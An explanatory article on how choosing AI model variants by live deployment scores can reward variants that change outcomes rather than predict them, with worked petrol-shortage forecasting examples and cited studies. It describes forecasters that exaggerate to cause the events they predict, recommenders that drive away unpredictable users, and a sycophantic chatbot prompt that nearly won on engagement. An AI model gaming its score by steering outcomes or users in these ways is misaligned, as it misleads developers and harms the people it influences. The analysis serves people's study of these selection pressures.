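# How choosing AI models by their deployment results can reward influence over outcomes

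## How developers choose among model versions by real-world results

In selection by deployment results, a developer tries several versions of an AI system on real users or real events and keeps the one that scores best. Companies behind chatbots, video feeds, food delivery and ride hailing all work this way. But an AI system's outputs can change the events used to score it. A forecast of a traffic jam sends drivers onto other roads, and a chatbot's answers affect whether the user comes back the next day. A version can therefore score best because it predicted what would happen or because it helped cause it, and the developer cannot tell which from the score alone.

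A *variant* is one of the versions being compared. Variants can be separately trained models, but they are often more closely related. A *checkpoint* is a saved state of a model during training, so a single training run can yield dozens of variants. A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the developer puts before every conversation, and changing it changes the model's behaviour without retraining. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in this way in January 2026. A *deployment metric* is a score that the developer measures once a variant is in real use, such as forecast accuracy on resolved events or the share of users who return.

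### The release sequence

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an overly flattering ChatGPT update that April, describes a typical process for developing and releasing a chatbot. Engineers train a general-purpose base model on example answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. They test many small changes to this training separately and combine them into a single candidate. They then run offline evaluations, which test skills such as mathematics, coding and chat without live users. Experienced staff also talk to the candidate at length, and it goes through separate safety checks. If it still looks like an improvement, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test, then looks at their thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage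 patterns to decide whether to launch it.

An *A/B test* randomly assigns users or cases to different variants and compares a deployment metric across the groups. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups comes from the variant or from chance. If the groups are large and users in one return noticeably more often, the variant very probably caused the difference.

Developers run both offline and live tests because the results often disagree. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) describes an "eval-engagement gap", in which an update passes thorough offline benchmarks but produces no gain in a live A/B test. This may be partly because a benchmark's questions stay the same whichever model answers them. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), which models such comparisons formally, describes live prompts as generated by the user and the model together,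 so two variants can face different conversations. A live test can also reward a variant for changing events, which an offline test on recorded events cannot do because those events have already happened.

The chosen version also affects how the next one is trained. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each launch, the team collected users' conversations with the new model and used them to help train its successor. It screened the resulting checkpoints offline, then ran a week-long A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the current one. Seven of the eight versions it deployed after the public launch raised engagement.

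A purer case, with no change to any model's weights, comes from Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, who ran eight rounds of selection on the system prompt of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In each round AI agents studied the latest conversations and wrote new prompts. Clinicians reviewed these, and one to three of them went live against the current prompt for about 48 hours. The score was the share of users who came back the next day. Leaving aside some safety checks, the rule for choosing the next prompt was

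$$p_{k+1} = \arg\max_{p \,\in\, \{p_k\} \cup S_k} \hat{R}(p),$$

where $p_k$ is the current prompt in round $k$, $S_k$ is the set of new candidates and $\hat{R}(p)$ is the measured score of prompt $p$. The current prompt competes too, so a round without a better candidate changes nothing. That happened once in the eight rounds.

These loops are getting faster. In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a system at YouTube in which AI agents propose and test changes, while engineers supply the initial idea and review the results. They put its throughput at around a hundred experiments a week, compared with between one and ten by hand.

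### Gradients inside, selection outside

It helps to see why developers need selection at all when they already have training. A modern model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its *weights*. To train it, engineers define a *loss*, a number that is high when the outputs are bad. The *gradient* of the loss lists, for every weight, how quickly the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A training step moves all the weights a little way downhill:

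$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. *Direct training* means changing a model's weights by gradient updates of this kind, computed from a loss or a reward.

Nobody can write a formula that links a model's weights to whether a particular person opens the app tomorrow, because that also depends on the rest of the person's day. Nie and colleagues therefore call engagement metrics "inherently non-differentiable". Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem, since it needs only a rating for each response and no formula for the rating. But it needs a great many ratings, and a week-long A/B test gives one result per variant. So Meta's team trained other models to predict which replies annotators would prefer and how users would react. It used those predictions to guide training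 and the A/B test to judge actual engagement.

Wang and colleagues write the same arrangement as two nested problems. In slightly simplified form:

$$\Phi^* = \arg\max_{\Phi} M\big(\theta^*(\Phi)\big), \qquad \theta^*(\Phi) = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{proxy}}(\theta, \Phi).$$

Here $\Phi$ is a configuration, which consists of the network's structure, the training algorithm, and the definition of the reward. For each $\Phi$, gradient training finds the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise a stand-in loss on logged data. The search over configurations then keeps the one with the best value of $M$, the metric that YouTube measures on live users.

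*Outer-loop selection* means keeping, dropping or copying whole model variants according to their scores, outside the training of any one of them. The name follows research on meta-learning, which uses machine learning to improve learning algorithms. As *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) explains, an inner loop in meta-learning does the learning, and an outer loop uses the results to judge which way of learning works best. Selection provides less detailed information than a gradient because it ranks finished variants without showing how to change any single weight. But the ranking reflects everything that affected the score, including a variant's indirect effects through users, borrowers or roads.

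### Accuracy metrics and engagement metrics

Deployment metrics fall into two broad families. Accuracy metrics, the first family, compare a forecast with what later happened, such as a ride-hailing app's estimated arrival time with the actual one. *MixTTE* (2026) describes a test at DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, that randomly split trip queries between the existing travel-time model and a new one, recorded how long each trip took, and compared the models' errors. The gains in such tests are often modest. In a similar comparison for Beijing, *DSETA* (2026) reports that the average error fell from 150 seconds to 140.

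Engagement metrics measure what users do, such as whether they return, how long they stay and whether they press thumbs up. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI plays down time spent and clicks as measures of success, but says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Nie and colleagues use two engagement metrics. "Breadth" is roughly the average share of days on which a user engages at all, and "depth" is the average amount of engagement among those who engage.

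### Foresight and influence

Banks routinely check credit models against what borrowers went on to do, which the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026) calls "outcomes analysis". A model's score on this check can rise because it predicts defaults more accurately or because its forecasts help cause them. In an example from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020), a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank therefore charges a high interest rate, and the high rate makes default more likely.

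Suppose a bank compares two versions of a model by their hit rate, the percentage of applicants flagged as risky who default. In this invented example, each version flags 100 applicants, and the bank charges all of them more for their loans.

| | Would default at the ordinary rate | Default at the higher rate | Recorded hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 30 | 45 | 45% |
| Variant B | 45 | 45 | 45% |

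Variant B is good at identifying people who will get into financial trouble whatever interest rate the bank charges. Variant A is worse at this, but it flags people on tight budgets, and the extra interest pushes 15 of them into financial trouble. As a result, the two variants have the same hit rate in the bank's records. If the current model has a hit rate of 40%, both variants beat it, although variant A would have done worse than the current model if nobody had acted on its forecasts.

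*Foresight* is the accuracy a variant would have even if its outputs reached nobody who could act on them. Variant A's foresight is 30%. *Outcome influence* is the causal effect of a variant's outputs on the outcomes by which it is scored, and here it adds the other 15 points. Randomising the applicants would not separate the two. A well-run A/B test gives an unbiased estimate of how much better one variant scores than another, but that estimate combines the effects of foresight and influence.

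Influence can run the other way too. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) points out that a model which predicts lower risk, and so leads to cheaper loans, could enable some people who had looked risky to pay the money back. And influence can make a good forecaster look bad. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, note that traffic predictions can be self-negating: drivers hear of a jam and avoid the road, and the jam never forms. The effect on traffic need not be small. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulated cities in which varying shares of drivers followed routes from Google Maps, TomTom and other services, and found that the recommendations substantially reshaped the use of the road network. A traffic model could also gain from its own influence, if its advice happened to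 spread cars in a way that made journey times more regular and thus easier to predict. (Researchers call forecasts that affect their own targets performative, and a model's expected loss on the data that arise once it is deployed its performative risk.)

Krueger and colleagues make the same point about content recommendation. If a developer scores a recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks, the score can rise because the predictions improve or because the users become easier to predict. The recommender can make its users more predictable by, for example, driving the unpredictable ones away.

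On engagement metrics such as the number of returning users, any gain that one chatbot variant makes over another is outcome influence. There is no pure foresight to measure, because a chatbot whose replies reached nobody would have no returning users. The useful distinction is between kinds of influence, but the count includes users who return because the chatbot solved a problem last time and users who return because it agreed with everything they wrote, without separating them.

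### Wanted and unwanted influence

A prediction's influence on its own outcome is often welcome. People buy forward collision warnings, for example, because a driver who is warned of a crash can prevent it. Fortune (2022) reported on a study in which cars with only the warning had 16% fewer rear-end crashes than cars without it, and cars that could also brake by themselves had 49% fewer. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) summarises a larger study, which found that automatic braking reduced these crashes by up to 52% in newer models. The 16% reduction shows the prediction's influence most clearly, because a warning without automatic braking can work only through the driver who receives it.

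Whether selection favours models that influence outcomes depends on the metric. If a manufacturer scored crash-warning systems by how many of their predicted crashes happened, every crash that a driver avoided after a warning would count as a false alarm, and the most useful system could rank last. If the manufacturer used crashes per mile driven instead, avoiding those crashes would improve the system's score.

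*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two medical examples in which a prediction affects the outcome it predicts. In the first, a hospital predicts that a patient is likely to be readmitted and arranges follow-up care, which prevents the readmission. In the second, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a different model predicts a high chance of death, and the patient dies. An evaluation based on accuracy alone would count the first prediction as an error and the second as correct.

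Whether a model influences outcomes matters less than whether the developer meant to reward that influence, which can be hard to tell from the metric. Zhu and colleagues chose next-day return to their mental-health chatbot as a stand-in for recovery, which is slow and expensive to measure, and they cite evidence that heavier users of the same chatbot improved more. They wanted people to come back because the chatbot was helping. But in one round, a candidate prompt with an acceptable return rate gave sycophantic replies in 13.8% of the messages they checked, compared with 2.7% for the prompt then in use. They ruled it out only because they checked for sycophancy separately.

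People who run or judge this kind of selection process still have to determine whether it rewards influence that the developer did not mean to reward and, if so, how strongly.

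## When a better score can come from changing the outcome

Comparing models by the scores they earn after deployment rewards a model for changing outcomes in ways that improve its score, while retraining a model on past outcomes does not. Researchers have worked out this difference most fully for forecasting, starting from two definitions of the best model.

### Stable models and optimal models

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's weights, as before, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises once a developer deploys that model. The model's performative risk, or expected loss on those data, is

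$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta),$$

where $z$ is one case with its outcome and $\ell$ is the loss. The weights appear twice because they determine the predictions and also, in part, the outcomes against which the developer checks them.

*Performative Prediction*, which introduced this framework, calls a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it produces, holding those data fixed. A developer who deployed it, collected fresh data and retrained would get the same model back. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of all, so that each competitor counts with the data it would itself have produced. In symbols, with $\phi$ standing for any other model:

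$$\text{stable: } \mathrm{PR}(\theta) \le \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\phi), \qquad \text{optimal: } \mathrm{PR}(\theta) \le \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\phi)}\, \ell(z;\phi).$$

The formulas differ only in what is inside $\mathcal{D}$. If no model affects the data, they select the same models. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that when models can affect the data, neither property implies the other.

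Stability is fairly easy to check, since the developer only has to look for a model that fits the current data better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because nothing in the data contradicts it, though another model might have a lower loss if deployed. Optimality is harder to check because data from one deployment generally don't show what data another model would have produced.

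### A forecast that moves its own event

Suppose a service publishes the probability that a city's petrol stations will run dry over a holiday weekend. A high forecast makes some drivers fill up early, which makes a shortage more likely. Write $q$ for the baseline probability of a shortage and $p$ for the forecast, and suppose that publishing $p$ moves the probability to

$$r = q + k(p - q).$$

The number $k$ measures the strength of the influence. At $k = 0.2$, raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises the probability of a shortage by 2 points. A forecast equal to the baseline leaves that probability unchanged.

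The service scores its forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting a shortage as 1 and no shortage as 0. A lower score is better. The Brier score is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which means that when forecasts cannot affect events, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) analyses what happens to such rules when forecasts do affect events, using several models of influence, including this one.

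The expected loss is

$$r(1-p)^2 + (1-r)p^2 = r(1-r) + (r-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty of the event itself, which is greatest at 50% and vanishes at 0% and 100%. The second is the penalty for a forecast that doesn't match the probability it brings about. Writing $d = p - q$ for the distance between forecast and baseline, and substituting for $r$, gives

$$L(d) = q(1-q) + kd(1-2q) + (1-2k)d^2.$$

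Suppose $q = 0.7$ and $k = 0.2$. To find the stable forecast, we treat the probability of a shortage, $r$, as fixed at the value set by the last forecast. The best reply is then to forecast $r$, so a stable forecast needs $p = r$, which happens only at $p = q = 0.70$. Its expected loss is 0.2100. Retraining approaches this forecast quickly. If the service starts at 0.90, shortages happen 74% of the time, so it moves its forecast to 0.74. The next rounds give 0.708 and then 0.702, because each round leaves only a fraction $k$ of the previous distance from 0.70.

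To find the optimal forecast, set the derivative of $L$ to zero, which for $k$ below one half gives

$$d = \frac{k(2q-1)}{2(1-2k)} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.067.$$

The optimal forecast is therefore about 0.767. It raises the probability of a shortage to about 0.713, and its expected loss is 0.2073.

So the better-scoring forecast is the less honest one. It overstates the risk by about five percentage points, which adds 0.0028 to the loss. But the extra shortages make the event less uncertain, which reduces the loss by 0.0055. The net reduction of 0.0027 is about 1.3% of the loss, so detecting it would take a great many events.

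Which forecast wins depends on whose events the developer uses to compare them:

| | Loss on events that follow a 0.70 forecast | Loss on events that follow a 0.767 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 0.70 | 0.2100 | 0.2047 |
| Forecast of 0.767 | 0.2144 | 0.2073 |

In each column, the forecast of 0.70 has the lower loss, so a developer who scores both forecasts on the same recorded events will prefer it, even if the forecast of 0.767 influenced those events. But a developer who deploys each forecast and scores it on the events recorded during its own deployment will pick 0.767, because its loss is 0.2073 and the loss for 0.70 is 0.2100.

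Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk along these lines. Suppose the current model is $\phi$ and the developer is considering $\theta$. Then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{steering}},$$

where $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D})$ is the expected loss of $\theta$ on data from $\mathcal{D}$. If the service switches from 0.70 to 0.767, the learning term is 0.2144, which is worse than the old forecast's 0.2100. The steering term is −0.0071 and more than makes up for it. Because a forecast of 0.70 leaves the event at its baseline, 0.2144 also measures the bolder forecast's foresight. The deployment score is the sum, and the sum hides a forecaster who got worse at forecasting.

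Gradients show why ordinary training misses the second term. The full derivative of the expected loss with respect to the forecast is

$$\frac{dL}{dp} = 2(p - r) + k(1-2p).$$

Supervised training on recorded outcomes uses only $2(p-r)$, since it treats each outcome as a fixed number. At a forecast of 0.70, that term is zero and training stops. The other term is −0.08 there, so a slightly higher forecast would reduce the loss, but nothing in the recorded data would update the weights in that direction.

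### When the influence pays

If $q$ isn't one half, a small exaggeration saves an amount proportional to $d$ and costs an amount proportional to $d^2$. For a small enough $d$ the saving is always larger, however weak the influence. The gain can still be tiny. For $k$ below one half, and as long as the optimal forecast lies between 0 and 1, it equals

$$\frac{k^2(2q-1)^2}{4(1-2k)}.$$

At $q = 0.7$, halving $k$ from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the gain from 0.0027 to 0.0005. Raising $k$ to 0.3 increases the gain to 0.009, and the optimal forecast is then 0.85. When $k$ is 0.375 or higher, predicting a shortage with certainty scores best.

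When the event starts with an even chance, $q = 0.5$, the term proportional to $d$ disappears and the loss is $0.25 + (1-2k)d^2$. If $k$ is below one half, any move away from 50% makes the score worse. Uncertainty is highest at 50% and changes little nearby, so a push in either direction reduces it by only $k^2d^2$, while the mismatch between the forecast and the event's probability adds $(1-k)^2d^2$ to the loss. If $k$ is above one half, the best forecasts are 0% and 100%, which score equally well. With $k = 0.6$, for example, a forecast of 100% raises the event's probability to 80% and lowers the loss from 0.25 to 0.20. A selection process would then reward a forecaster as much for causing shortages as for preventing them.

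Self-negating forecasts follow the same formula with a negative $k$. If $k = -0.2$ and $q = 0.7$, the optimal forecast is about 0.67. The service plays down the shortage, which makes drivers careless and raises the probability of a shortage slightly, to about 70.6%. The forecast is now too low rather than too high, but it still makes the more probable outcome even more likely.

Chan proves that under this model of influence, the honest forecast does not maximise the expected score for any strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, when the baseline is anything other than 0%, 50% or 100%. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, reach a similar result for a much wider range of ways in which events might respond to a forecast. In their simulations, which used five possible outcomes and randomly generated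 responses, the best-scoring forecast differed from the true probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of probabilities.

It would be a mistake, though, to read "stable" as "free of influence". Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the strength of the forecast, so that a forecast $p$ leads to a run with probability

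$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling, in that each equals the probability it brings about. A service that retrains repeatedly will settle at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above. Retraining can therefore lock in a forecast of disaster, but whether it does depends on the starting point, not the score.

Comparing deployed forecasts by their Brier scores does favor one of them. The stable forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected loss of 0.09, and the best of the low forecasts, at about 3%, has a loss of 0.078. A forecast that a run is certain leads to a run 94.6% of the time and has a loss of 0.054, the lowest of all. Selection by this score would therefore favor the forecaster that causes bank runs, only because runs are then slightly easier to predict than calm.

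### Two kinds of regret

Retraining does not always settle on a stable model. *Performative Prediction* proves that it does when the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly a bowl with no flat stretches) and changes in the model affect the data only weakly and gradually. The paper also gives a case with no stable model. Suppose drivers stay away and no jam forms whenever the forecast probability of a jam is above one half, and a jam always forms otherwise. A service that retrains on the latest outcome will keep alternating between forecasts of 0 and 1, and every forecast will be completely wrong.

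Farina and Perdomo (2026) show in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that randomising among models avoids this problem. They consider algorithms that repeatedly deploy a model and update it after each outcome. The *regret* of such an algorithm is its total loss minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same outcomes. In a no-regret algorithm, the average regret per round shrinks to zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that if a developer runs any deterministic algorithm of this kind with a bounded loss, then picks at random among the models it produced, the mixture is stable up to an error equal to the average regret. They make no assumption about how people respond. In the traffic example, refitting on the whole history brings the forecasts close to one half, which also happens to be the performative optimum.

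This theorem matters for selection because a no-regret algorithm may work by comparing models. Comparing models doesn't reward influence as long as every model is scored on the same recorded outcomes.

For influence to pay, the comparison has to let the outcomes vary with the model, and that is what *performative regret* does. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, define it over $T$ deployments as

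$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{PR}(\theta_t) - \min_{\theta} \mathrm{PR}(\theta) \Big).$$

Performative regret compares a service's loss with that of the performatively optimal model, scored on the data that model would have produced. A petrol service that always forecast 0.70 would have no ordinary regret on average, since no other fixed forecast would do better on the events that followed. Its performative regret would stay at 0.0027 per event however long it ran. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that in general a method that converges only to stable models cannot bring its average performative regret down to zero.

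To reduce performative regret, a developer has to deploy different models and see how they perform. Statisticians call this a *bandit* problem because it resembles that of a gambler who learns what each slot machine pays only by playing it. An A/B test that keeps the variant with the lowest measured loss is a crude bandit method. It needs no theory of how people respond to the model, because the measured loss already reflects their response.

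Jagadeesan and colleagues use a less crude method. After each deployment, the developer sees the outcomes as well as the score, and can calculate how any other model would have done on those same outcomes. The developer still doesn't know how far the outcomes would shift if it deployed that other model. But given a limit on how sharply the data can respond to a change of model, it can put a range around each untried model's performative risk and rule out the bad ones without deploying them. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest that for a traffic app, the limit might be proportional to the number of users. As the limit approaches zero, the developer can compare every model from a single deployment with enough data.

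When models have real influence over outcomes, the search is slow. The guaranteed limit on the gap between the model the method finds and the optimum shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(d+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of deployments and $d$ measures how many dimensions the search has to cover. With $d = 3$, halving this limit takes about 32 times as many deployments. In a related paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo remark that a large social media platform might manage only a few dozen deployments a year. So the theory shows the direction in which comparing deployments pushes the choice of model, but it gives no reason to expect a handful of A/B tests to reach the optimum.

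A variant's score in a test may also differ from its score after full release. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions that affect a sample, such as an app's existing users, differently from the wider population. In its worst case, the predictions make themselves true in the sample but false in the population. Traffic advice could plausibly work this way. An app that predicts a side road will be clear may be right if it sends a tenth of drivers there, but sending everyone would block the road. A variant can therefore win a small trial through influence that lowers its score after full release.

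A developer's ability to change outcomes limits how much it can raise its accuracy score by doing so. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this ability *performative power*, the average change in people's data that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm. They show that, under some regularity conditions, the benefit of steering outcomes is at most a constant times this power. A firm with no such power can improve its score only by predicting better.

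### Gradients and evolution

In the petrol example, a forecast affects the event it is about. A model might also make *later* cases easier, as the recommender in Krueger and colleagues' example does by driving away unpredictable users. In 2019, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum with many AI safety researchers, debated whether training would favour this.

Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, argued that supervised learning mostly would not teach a model to improve its score by changing outcomes. A neural network might accept a slightly worse answer on one example to make the next one much easier. On the next example, the gradient strengthens whichever weights produced the correct answer, and gives no special credit to the weights that made the example easy. Other parts of the network can therefore benefit without contributing to the worse answer, and Demski compares them to parasites.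 The worse answer on the first example also produces a gradient against the manipulation. Demski adds that reinforcement learning is different because it explicitly tracks how actions affect rewards over time.

A commenter on Demski's follow-up post, *Defining Myopia* (2019), proposed that evolutionary algorithms would behave differently from gradient descent. These algorithms keep a population of models, discard those that score badly, and copy the others with small random changes. In the commenter's example, a model must predict random labels in round 1, so nothing it does can beat chance. But if one of its parameters, $\theta_8$, is large, its outputs in round 1 make the examples in round 2 more predictable. The parameter does not directly affect the predictions in round 2. Gradient descent therefore does not favor increasing it in either round. Under evolution, the commenter argued, models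 with a large $\theta_8$ would score better in round 2 and leave more copies.

Demski replied that this fails if all the models in the population face the same examples. When some of them make round 2 easier, they make it easier for all of them, so a large $\theta_8$ gives no advantage. The commenter agreed and withdrew the argument.

After the correction, a narrower version still holds when each model sees only the later examples that its own outputs have shaped. Suppose two variants run in separate cities and both get 50% right in round 1. In round 2, the variant with a large $\theta_8$ gets 60% right and the other stays at 50%. The developer keeps the variant with the large $\theta_8$ because it scores 55% overall and the other scores 50%, even though no gradient ever favoured the parameter. Population-based training, in which copies of better-scoring models replace worse ones during training,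 can allow the same kind of selection if it keeps the models' data separate.

Scoring each forecast only on its own event would remove this incentive but not the one in the petrol example. *Defining Myopia* makes a similar point about "myopic" systems, which aim only at the next reward. They have no incentive to give up accuracy now for easier cases later, but they may still choose among self-fulfilling prophecies because doing so improves their score on the current case.

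A more basic objection is that selection needs variants that differ in influence. If every candidate has the same value of $\theta_8$, none can win because of it, and an A/B test creates no new variants. Evolutionary algorithms create them by random mutation, but mutation can also remove a useful value, as Demski pointed out. The objection is serious for elaborate schemes, which would have to arise by chance before anyone could select them. It is weaker for simple traits. In the petrol example, one forecaster only had to be a little bolder than the other, and separately trained models or differently worded prompts could easily differ by that much.

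If the petrol service picks the 0.767 forecast and then retrains before the next round on the shortages that followed, the forecast drops to 0.713 and most of the exaggeration is gone. Retraining removes this sort of influence because the influence makes the forecast less accurate on the recorded data. A parameter like $\theta_8$ doesn't reduce accuracy on any example, so gradient training doesn't tend to produce or remove it.

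## Which version gets the credit for an influenced outcome

A variant that changes an event gains an advantage only if its rivals gain less from the change, which depends on how the developer runs the test. In the petrol example, publishing a forecast $p$ moves the probability of a shortage from its baseline $q$ to $q + k(p-q)$, with $q = 0.7$ and $k = 0.2$. One variant honestly forecasts 0.70. The second variant forecasts 0.767, which scores best when no other forecast affects the event.

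The service could compare the two in at least four ways. The table gives their expected Brier scores, where lower is better.

| How the service runs the test | Forecast of 0.70 | Forecast of 0.767 |
|---|---|---|
| Each city gets only one of the forecasts | 0.2100 | 0.2073 |
| In one city, 10% of drivers see 0.70 and 90% see 0.767 | 0.2052 | 0.2080 |
| The forecasts take turns, and 30% of each one's influence falls in the other's turn | 0.2084 | 0.2095 |
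| All drivers see 0.70, and the service records 0.767 without publishing it | 0.2100 | 0.2144 |

The influential forecast wins only the first test.

### Separate outcomes

In the first test, the service covers many similar cities and randomly gives each city one of the forecasts. In this test with *separate outcomes*, the developer scores each variant on outcomes that only its own outputs could affect. The extra shortages that the forecast of 0.767 causes therefore improve only that variant's score.

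The variants in an ordinary A/B test of a chatbot also have roughly separate outcomes. Each user talks to one variant, and whether that user comes back tomorrow doesn't depend on what the other variant wrote to other users. A variant with 1% of the traffic is still the only variant influencing its own users, and it gets all the credit for that influence.

A small change can earn a lot of credit this way. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a Chinese short-video platform's attempt to get people to go to bed earlier. For about a week, the platform took a random 10% of its users and slightly raised the ranking scores of videos in which a celebrity told viewers to get some sleep. The boost applied between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped once a user had received one such video, so it affected at most about one in 400 of the videos in a typical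 user's daily feed. About 18% of the boosted group received a sleep video, compared with 2% of the control group. Late-night use went up by 14.75% relative to the control group, so a platform selecting for engagement would have kept the sleep reminders. Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from people's reactions to the celebrities and adjusted their feeds.

### Shared outcomes

In the second test, drivers in the same city see different forecasts of the same weekend. This test has *shared outcomes*, meaning the developer scores all variants on the same events, whichever variant affected them. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) studies the general case, in which data respond to several competing models at once. Farina and Perdomo give the example of navigation apps, whose routes together determine how long everyone's commute takes.

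Let $w$ be the share of drivers who see the influential forecast, and suppose that a forecast's influence is proportional to its share. The honest forecast equals the baseline and so doesn't move the event. The probability of a shortage is then

$$r = q + kw(p-q) = 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.067 \approx 0.712.$$

The honest forecast now has a loss of about 0.205 and the influential one about 0.208. If all drivers had seen the honest forecast, its loss would have been 0.210. Its loss is lower here because the influential forecast made the event more predictable, and it is lower than the influential forecast's because the honest forecast is closer to the resulting probability.

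The influential forecast can still win if it moves the event far enough. The event's own uncertainty adds the same amount to both losses, so only each forecast's distance from $r$ matters. Writing $d = p - q$ for the gap between the forecasts, the honest forecast is $kwd$ away from $r$ and the influential one is $(1-kw)d$ away. The influential forecast therefore wins only if $1 - kw < kw$, or

$$kw > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

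When the versions share an outcome, influence is rewarded only if the forecast pulls the event more than halfway towards itself. With $k = 0.2$, this can't happen even if every driver sees the forecast. With $k = 0.6$, more than 83% of drivers have to see it. If the drivers are split evenly, $k$ has to be above 1, which means the event moves further than the forecast. With separate outcomes, even weak influence is rewarded unless the baseline is exactly 50%.

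The condition assumes that the rival forecasts the baseline exactly. When both forecasts are imperfect and similarly accurate, much weaker influence can change which one wins. Suppose the rival forecasts 0.65. If neither forecast affected the probability of a shortage, the rival would win, since it is 0.05 from the baseline and the influential forecast is 0.067 away. With $k = 0.2$ and the same traffic shares as before, the probability of a shortage becomes 0.711. That is 0.056 from the influential forecast and 0.061 from its rival, so the influential forecast wins.

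The developer also has to compare scores from the same test. The influential forecast's score of 0.2080 is worse than its rival's but better than the 0.2100 recorded before the test. A developer who compares it with the old figure will think the forecast has improved.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proves a result with no threshold, for a different kind of forecast. Models forecast what would happen under each possible action, a decision-maker picks an action, and only the forecasts for that action are scored. A single model scored on accuracy can then gain by misreporting. In one example, action A succeeds half the time and action B a quarter of the time. The outcome of B is easier to predict, so the model scores better if it puts A's chance of success at only 20% and the decision-maker therefore chooses B. Hudson's remedy is to subtract the average score of the other models from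 each model's score. Steering the decision-maker towards an easy action then doesn't raise a model's score, because it makes the task easier for every model. No threshold is needed because, once the decision-maker has chosen an action, a forecast can no longer move the outcome closer to what it predicted.

When variants are scored on the same events, picking the best scorer also depends only on the differences between their scores. Weak influence is therefore unlikely to decide the winner of a contest on elections, prices or other public events unless the scores are close. A new variant with a small share of the readers has a small $w$, and its rivals benefit from any change it makes to the outcome. Selection acts on influence far more strongly in per-user engagement tests, because each variant keeps the whole benefit of its influence on its users.

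A developer can't fix this by scoring two chatbots on a shared outcome, such as the total number of returning users, because they would always tie. Two forecasters can be scored on the same event because their predictions can differ. Travel-time models have partly shared outcomes. A driver who changes route after seeing an estimate mainly affects their own trip, but if enough drivers do so, the resulting congestion slows trips in both groups.

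### One variant after another

A developer can also run a *switchback experiment*, using one variant for a while, switching to the other, and then switching back. If each variant's influence ended with its turn, the outcomes would be separate and the forecast of 0.767 would win, but influence often lasts longer. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes an online shop in which one algorithm recommends a product and the customer buys it after the shop has switched to the other algorithm, which may then get the credit for the sale.

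Statisticians call such a delayed effect *carryover*, and *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) traces the first formal discussion of it to Cochran in 1939. In the petrol example, carryover occurs if the forecasts alternate and a fraction $c$ of each forecast's influence falls in the other's turn. The outcomes are separate when $c = 0$, and when $c = 0.5$ the result is the same as with shared outcomes and an even split of drivers. With the numbers used here, the influential forecast wins if $c$ is below about 0.21 and loses if it is above.

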